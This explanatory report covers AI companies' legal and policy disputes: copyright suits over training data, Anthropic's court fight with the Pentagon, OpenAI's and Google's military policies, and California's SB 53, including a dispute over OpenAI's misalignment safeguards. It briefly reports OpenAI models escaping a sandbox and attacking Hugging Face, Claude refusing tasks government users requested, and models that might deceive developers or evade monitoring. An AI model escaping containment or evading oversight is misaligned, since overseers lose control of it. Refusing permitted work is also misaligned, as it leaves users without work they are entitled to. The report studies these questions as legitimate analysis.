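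The library is evidence of a purpose that Anthropic did not describe in its 2023 comment to the Copyright Office. Anthropic wrote that copying for training was "merely an intermediate step" toward statistical analysis. It listed its sources as publicly available information on the internet, commercially obtained datasets, material from users and contractors, and data it generated itself. It also said it carried out "legal and ethical diligence" on the data it used. Anthropic had already downloaded the pirated books by then but did not mention them.

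When it settled, Anthropic said it had not used the pirated works in any model it released to the public. If so, the list it gave the Copyright Office may have been accurate, because the Office had asked only what materials companies used for training. Even then, officials reading the list would have had no reason to suspect that the company kept a library of pirated books. The settlement paid authors for the copying, not for anything Anthropic had told the government.

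### Kadrey v. Meta and the New York case

Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The evidence before him was that Llama would not produce more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to extract them. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. Both findings can be true, since the researchers tested continuations of about 38 words at a time. A limit on continuous quotation is therefore weak evidence of how much of a book the weights contain.

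In its account of the New York Times lawsuit, OpenAI cites the rulings by Judges Alsup and Chhabria as confirmation that training is "highly transformative and protected by fair use". The account omits Alsup's decision on the pirated library and Chhabria's warning that he had found only that the plaintiffs made the wrong arguments, not that Meta's training was lawful.

The New York case may produce a more direct ruling on OpenAI's own conduct. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide fair use without a trial, and on 6 November 2026 he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The US government supports OpenAI and Microsoft, while the Wikimedia Foundation supports neither side. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the foundation considers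 the training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. A model could copy an article this way without having memorised any of it.

The law professor Matthew Sag argues that the court should judge a model by its outputs "under realistic conditions" (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, 2026). OpenAI quotes his brief approvingly, and this standard would favour its count of 24 reproductions over the researchers' extraction tests. Sag also argues that OpenAI's acquisition of training material from "unsavory sources" is not a distinct use. Judge Alsup took the opposite approach when he ruled on Anthropic's library, and Judge Stein has yet to rule.

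## Limits on military use: Anthropic's lawsuit and OpenAI's Pentagon contract

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell AI to the US military, and each has at some point publicly ruled out some military uses of its technology. OpenAI and Google later dropped their broadest restrictions. Anthropic kept two restrictions, and in 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, cut the company out of its supply chain. Anthropic's lawsuits over that decision produced sworn evidence about how much a supplier can know once its model is running on a classified network.

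### What Anthropic sold and what it forbade

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. That June Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that allowed government customers to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, but it kept its general bans on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

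By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's suppliers permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, though the surveillance ban protected only Americans. So Anthropic had loosened its rules considerably as its military business grew, and it was never opposed to military work in general.

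Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Pentagon different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. A more reliable model could remove that objection. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A better model would not resolve the first of these concerns, which is about what the law should allow.

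### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but not the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

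Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation would imply that Claude is a danger to national security, while using the Act would imply that it is essential.

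Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He said Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later described two incidents in sworn declarations that bear on this claim:

- At a meeting in December 2025, Michael said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.
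- An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation while speaking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two cases, found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation in question, or that Anthropic did nothing to stop it. His public statement is therefore fairly consistent with the record, but the offer of real-time exceptions is harder to reconcile with it. The exceptions would have loosened a limit rather than added one, but executives would have judged individual operations by telephone, which is close to acting "ad hoc".

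On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. His department completed the paperwork on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

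### What a supplier can see on a classified network

The memorandum Michael wrote to justify the designation warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The government did not dispute their description of how Claude reaches the Pentagon:

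1. Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors.
2. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test the model before approving it. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.
3. Once the model is running, it does not change. Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down.
4. Anthropic cannot see what users type. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but the company cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything.
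5. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which goes through the same tests and replaces the old model only if the Pentagon approves.

These sworn declarations forced the government to narrow its case. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

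The same evidence shows that Anthropic can do little to enforce its two limits, which exist only in the contract. Its own systems would not reveal a violation by a military user, so the company would have to hear of it from a contractor, an official or a journalist before it could complain or go to court. When one of its executives asked a contractor about an operation, the Pentagon listed the question among its reasons for considering the company a threat.

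*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that appeal judges in Washington stressed that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. Judge Lin emphasized that Anthropic has no control over a deployed model. Both can be true, because Anthropic can train Claude to refuse certain requests before handing the model over. In the one example of a refusal that Judge Lin's ruling discusses, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

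According to Courthouse News, Judge Gregory Katsas asked at a hearing in May 2026 why Anthropic did not simply build its limit on autonomous weapons into the model. Anthropic's lawyer replied that this was not currently possible.

### Claude in the Maven targeting system

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, an AI targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time. If so, the Pentagon was relying on Anthropic's model in combat, as the six-month phase-out allowed, while preparing to declare the company a security risk.

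One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Journalists citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. According to a June report in The Next Web, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

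Amodei's answer is consistent with the sworn declarations. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, so it cannot know which of them contributed to a particular strike. Amodei could have asked the Pentagon or Palantir, but neither had to tell him. Anthropic therefore cannot assure the public that the military is respecting Anthropic's limits, and its assurance that a human decides must be based on what the Pentagon or its contractors have told it.

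Using Claude in Maven would not in itself break Anthropic's policy, which forbids lethal autonomous warfare but not help with choosing targets. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though the reviews weren't necessarily hasty, because many officers can review targets at the same time. That pace still raises the question of how much checking a person must do before a strike stops being autonomous, which the published descriptions of Anthropic's limit don't specify. Someone who read that the company refuses to support autonomous weapons might be surprised that its model was reportedly helping to select targets at that speed.

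### The government's case against vendor limits

The government's central argument rests on democratic authority, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not a software company's chief executive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The appeal judges in Washington made the same point when they wrote that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

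There is also a practical argument that a commander planning an operation needs to know that the software will work and that nobody will dispute the contract halfway through. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, and filed a brief supporting the government.

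The government also argued that it could not rule out hidden problems by testing. Fortune (2026) reports that its lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them. This difficulty is real, but it applies to every large model, including those of Anthropic's competitors. The government conceded this and told Judge Lin that the difference was a lack of trust in Anthropic.

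The argument from democratic authority is stronger against the surveillance limit than against the weapons limit. Amodei presented the weapons limit as technical advice, like a manufacturer's warning not to rely on a product in certain conditions. Anthropic's argument that surveillance law is out of date is a political judgement that normally belongs to Congress. A private contract is an odd substitute for legislation, even if Congress is slow to act, particularly when the public cannot read the contract and the supplier cannot check compliance.

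Even if the argument is right, it mostly justifies buying from another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch, and Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so. According to Fox News, the Pentagon denied in February that it wanted to use AI for either forbidden purpose. If both sides meant what they said, they were arguing over who had the right to decide, not over anything the military planned to do.

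### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, and it filed both on 9 March. The San Francisco case, assigned to Judge Lin, challenged his use of section 3252 of the military procurement code. Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, where Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026) opened the second case.

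Judge Lin blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. In its *Order* (2026), the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, and found that the balance favored the government.

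The final rulings differed just as much. On 27 August, Judge Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on most of its claims. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company by two votes to one.

| Question | Judge Lin, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do Anthropic's contract terms make it a supply chain risk? | No, the law covers covert sabotage by an adversary | Yes, whatever the company's motive |
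| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it got no notice before the penalties | Yes, it got prompt notice and could contest the decision |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, whereas the 2018 act covers any person who may "manipulate" one. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without bad intent, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief for Anthropic. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion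 by deceptive means. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, any contractor is a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, which the different wording cannot explain. Judge Lin relied on what officials had written at the time. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic had also worked under the same two limits for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a top secret clearance and raised no concern about its supply chain. This is strong evidence that the publicity mattered. The majority in Washington also had a reasonable point, since Anthropic had publicly advocated AI safety for years and the Pentagon acted only after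 the company had finally refused the contract term.

Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. In California, the government appealed against the preliminary injunction in April, but both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal against the final judgment as well.

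For now, the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its business with defence contractors that is unrelated to their military work. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the wider boycott.

Anthropic told Judge Lin that it estimated the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, though the injunction prevented most of the damage. Still, the company refused the Pentagon's terms after Hegseth had told it what would follow, which is better evidence that it meant its two limits than any policy document could be. Other suppliers may conclude from the D.C. Circuit's decision that they now risk exclusion if they insist on a clear limit, but not if they agree to vaguer wording.

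### OpenAI's ban and its Pentagon contract

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. That month The Intercept reported that the company had deleted those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said it rewrote the policy to make its rules clearer. It also said that some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, fit its mission.

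OpenAI changed its policy and did not announce the most important part of the change. There is little evidence that anyone broke the old rule. The Intercept later reported that in October 2023, while the ban was still in force, Microsoft had suggested battlefield uses for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to the Pentagon. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, and OpenAI said it had no part in the pitch. The pitch does not show that the Pentagon used DALL-E, but it does show how a partner can offer customers something that a developer's own policy appears to forbid.

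OpenAI expanded its military work. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defence against drones, and in June 2025 it won its own Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. On the night of 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic, Altman said OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. The contract is part of the business that OpenAI's nonprofit oversees under the company's restructuring agreements with California and Delaware.

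OpenAI announced three limits on the military's use of its technology: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The first two sound almost identical to the limits that had just led to Anthropic's removal from the supply chain. OpenAI's published contract wording is more permissive, because it starts by allowing "all lawful purposes".

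| Use | Anthropic's limit | OpenAI's published contract wording |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The system will not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |

The clause on weapons depends on rules that the Pentagon partly writes itself. Its main directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban such weapons. OpenAI said the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not weaken the protection. The published text cites the directive by its date, January 2023, but the phrase about where policy requires human control has no date, and the Pentagon could argue that it means whatever policy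 is in force at the time.

The first version of the surveillance clause barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI added the ban on intentional surveillance and extended it to personal data bought from commercial brokers, which addresses much of Amodei's worry about gaps in the law. Altman admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The word "intentionally" could still allow the military to collect information about Americans while looking for something else.

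In a memo to employees that leaked in March, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" and some of OpenAI's and the Pentagon's claims "straight up lies". He later apologised for the memo's tone. His judgement deserves somewhat less weight because OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken over his customer, but the published wording does support the narrower complaint that OpenAI's headline limits sounded firmer than those in its contract.

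OpenAI's best answer is that it has safeguards beyond the contract. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems, and involve employees with security clearances, which it said would let it verify independently that nobody crossed its limits. If that is accurate, OpenAI can see and control more than Anthropic could with Claude Gov, and the Pentagon accepted more technical involvement from OpenAI than it had from Anthropic, which it accused of wanting an operational veto. Outsiders cannot check the claim, because OpenAI published only extracts from the contract and the system runs on a classified network.

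### Google's weapons pledge

Google made its promise after thousands of its employees protested in 2018 against a contract to analyse drone footage for an earlier version of Maven. The company decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It said at the time that it would continue other work with the military.

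On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. In a blog post the same day, two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it does not rule out any category of weapon.

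Google was more open than OpenAI because it published its new principles and a justification together. But the post did not clearly say that Google had dropped its weapons pledge, and journalists had to compare the two versions. Neither company's change proves that its original promise was insincere. Google kept its list for almost seven years, and both companies could cite new circumstances, such as the war in Ukraine and competition with China. Employees who joined because of the old promises still have a fair grievance, and the changes show that a promise about weapons gives little assurance when the company can delete it on its own.

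The military would break a limit if, for example, it used a model to sift bulk data on Americans while the supplier's contract still prohibited it. In Anthropic's case, the proof would probably be in classified prompts that the company has sworn it cannot read.

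## California's law on published safety frameworks and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can now fine a developer that ignores its own framework, whereas before the developer risked bad publicity and perhaps a consumer protection case. But each company writes its own framework, so the state can enforce only what the company chose to promise. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it, in a dispute that centered on one line in a table.

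### Which developers and models the law covers

The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model by the amount of computing its developer used to train it. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

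The law addresses only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot's contribution to one person's death therefore falls outside the definition.

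### What developers must publish and report

Large frontier developers have four main duties:

- They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. It has to address ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and risks from internal use. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. Developers must review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.
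- They must publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. It summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.
- They must send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default interval is three months, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule.
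- They must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but their transparency reports need to include only basic information, such as a model's release date, intended uses and restrictions.

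No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so it does not excuse a company that breaks its framework because it honestly misread the wording.

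### Penalties and whistleblowers

A large developer that violates these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The law does not define what counts as a single violation, so the total could be higher if a court counted each model or each false statement separately. The penalty section does not mention smaller developers, even though the ban on misleading statements applies to them.

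Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. An earlier draft would also have let the attorney general issue regulations, but Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told a legislative hearing that the final amendments removed that power, according to a CalMatters transcript. The attorney general therefore cannot issue a rule in advance to settle what a vague framework means. A private plaintiff who had lost money might try to base an "unlawful" claim under the Unfair Competition Law on a violation of SB 53, but courts have not decided whether that would work.

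Outsiders can rarely see whether a company follows its framework, so enforcement depends heavily on employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. These protections do not cover disclosures to journalists or outside researchers. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

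An employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company directly. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

### The line in OpenAI's framework

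OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Fortune reported that Sam Altman announced it as the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. It succeeded in 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The system card was more cautious than Altman about the rating, stating that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do what "High" requires but could not rule this out. OpenAI therefore treated the model as High and activated "the associated safeguards".

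The Midas Project, the watchdog group that also tracks the Seoul commitments, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place one of those safeguards, the protections against misalignment that its framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions and might deceive them, hide its abilities or sabotage their research. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

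The relevant wording comes from a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that describes each risk in one column and lists the safeguards in another.

| Where the wording appears | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| Framework, safeguards for High cybersecurity | OpenAI must have strong protections against misalignment, of the kind Appendix C.2 describes, "for large-scale internal deployment" |
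| Framework, risks of High cybersecurity | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that can bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks |
| System card, ten months later | OpenAI meant to require these protections only if a model has High hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said the requirement did not apply because GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It acknowledged in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a future version.

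### Testing the two readings

The Midas Project's reading fits the words better. The line about safeguards sets one condition, that the internal deployment be large-scale. OpenAI could have added autonomy as a second condition but did not. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, said of the framework, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The framework's structure gives some support to OpenAI's reading. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and OpenAI selects safeguards by first identifying how a risk could plausibly arise in a given deployment. The only misalignment risk in the cybersecurity row involves a model with long-range autonomy, so if a model cannot act alone for long, there may be little for the safeguard to prevent. When the framework came out, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman read the line as requiring misalignment safeguards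 for large-scale internal deployment, but he added "probably" (*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, 2025). He wrote this ten months before the dispute, which suggests the line was already ambiguous.

A separate table in the framework also mentions long-range autonomy, but it does not settle the matter. In the row on autonomy, OpenAI promises a report on misalignment safeguards "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any of its main risk categories. Read literally, this promise would cover GPT-5.3-Codex whether or not the model had long-range autonomy. But the table lists the promise as a potential response to autonomy, so OpenAI could argue that it applies only to models with long-range autonomy.

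Appendix C.2, which the disputed line cites, lists several ways to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, including showing that the model lacks the autonomy to do so. A lack of autonomy is therefore already one way to satisfy the requirement, which weakens OpenAI's claim that autonomy must also be a condition for the requirement to apply. The appendix also gives OpenAI its best fallback defence, which is to accept the Midas Project's reading and argue that it met the requirement by showing that the model wasn't autonomous enough.

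OpenAI's evidence for that defence was weak. The company admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well models carry out tasks on the command line. A spokesperson said that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the results. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

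The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI credited the model with "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it keep making progress on difficult problems after tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of complex, multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other tests, it often asked for hints or gave up, despite instructions not to.

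OpenAI assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it couldn't rule this out, but assumed that the model fell short on autonomy even though it lacked a reliable test. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but the system reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, and OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a report on safeguards for internal deployment.

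Which reading a court adopted would largely determine what each side had to prove. If the safeguards were mandatory, the attorney general could rely on OpenAI's account of its monitoring and ask what else it had in place. If they were required only for an autonomous model, the attorney general would have to show that the model was autonomous, using tests that OpenAI says do not yet exist. SB 53 does not specify how a court should read an ambiguous framework. A judge might interpret the ambiguity against the company that wrote the framework, or might hesitate to penalize it for breaking an unclear rule.

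OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in the system card on the day of release, which weakens any claim that it misled the public. But it could have avoided most of the dispute by amending the framework, since SB 53 lets a developer change a promise and then publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires a company only to choose a plan, communicate honestly about it and follow it.

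### No public SB 53 case so far

California does not appear to have brought any action over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The state's later action against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation into that attack and broader monitoring of the industry's compliance with California law. The state sued in November, and the caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, not SB 53.

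The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 prohibits. The state may be relying on older laws partly because SB 53's enforcement section provides only for penalties, while the state is also asking the court to order changes at OpenAI. Older laws also avoid the arguments about computing thresholds and the wording of a framework.

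### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI designates it as the framework that SB 53 requires, and it also serves as the public summary of the framework that the EU's code of practice requires. The older Preparedness Framework continues alongside it and, according to OpenAI, covers practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

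The two documents describe the most dangerous levels of hacking ability in almost the same words, but they promise different responses.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the highest cybersecurity level | OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls | No specific response |
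| A model reaches the level below | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse and misalignment | No specific response; OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures for all risks |
| A model's remaining risk is too high | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce it | No deployment until further measures sufficiently reduce it |
| Internal use | Covers internal-only agents that substantially advance the frontier | Covers models released externally, and "in some cases internally" |
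| Which models it covers | Depends mainly on what a model can do | Depends on legal definitions, including computing thresholds |

The newer framework retains the promise not to release a model whose risks are too high, but drops the explicit promise to halt development and the specific safeguards, including the line that caused the February dispute. OpenAI could now internally deploy a model with High hacking ability without the disputed protections, and the attorney general would struggle to show that the company had broken its statutory framework.

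In other respects the newer document is broader. Following SB 53, it counts harm as severe above 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the older one starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It also covers using models to manipulate public opinion, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. Its approach to that risk is still "exploratory".

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for keeping two documents. The Preparedness Framework is partly a research plan, and a company might stop publishing ambitious plans if every sentence in them could lead to a fine. OpenAI (2026) calls the older document "the foundation" of its approach and states in the newer one that the two together describe its practices. A prosecutor could cite that sentence to argue that the older promises still count, but the explicit designation of the newer document makes that argument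 difficult.

The halt on development became important two months later. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts thought the models that attacked Hugging Face had reached the highest level, Critical. Johnston agreed, on a plain reading of the test, but noted that one version of it requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", which the attack might not have shown. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had reached Critical. If they had, the older framework would have required OpenAI to stop developing them until it had specified stronger safeguards. SB 53 probably would not have required this, because by then OpenAI had designated a framework without that promise.

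It is also unclear which document was OpenAI's statutory framework in February. The Midas Project assumed it was the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI did not dispute this in its reported reply. If the assumption was right, OpenAI has since replaced a more demanding statutory framework with a less demanding one. The law allows this as long as the company publishes a justification.

### The computing threshold

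In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. If Kaplan's count includes fine-tuning and other later training, as the law's does, most of Anthropic's 2026 models were not frontier models under the law.

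Anthropic probably remains covered. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold, and Kaplan wrote only that "most" models were below it. But many of the law's duties apply model by model. For a Claude model below the threshold, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report, disclose an incident or apply its framework. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but for such a model they would be voluntary, as they were before the law.

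The law's whistleblower protections would be less affected, because they refer to risks from "foundation models", a category with no computing threshold. A safety employee at Anthropic could report a catastrophic risk from a smaller Claude model and still be protected from retaliation.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had usually been too high, so researchers outside Anthropic may have assumed that the law covered models it did not. The same uncertainty affects the February dispute, since a court would need to know how much compute OpenAI used for GPT-5.3-Codex.

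A computing threshold lets a developer calculate in advance whether a model will be covered, but it becomes a poor measure of danger when developers find ways to train better models with less computing. The definition also does not mention the computing used for a larger model whose outputs a developer uses to train a smaller one. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions. The department must take into account how easily outsiders can verify which models are covered, and only the legislature can change the definitions.

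### Why the law missed internal testing

SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident explains why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law recognises four kinds:

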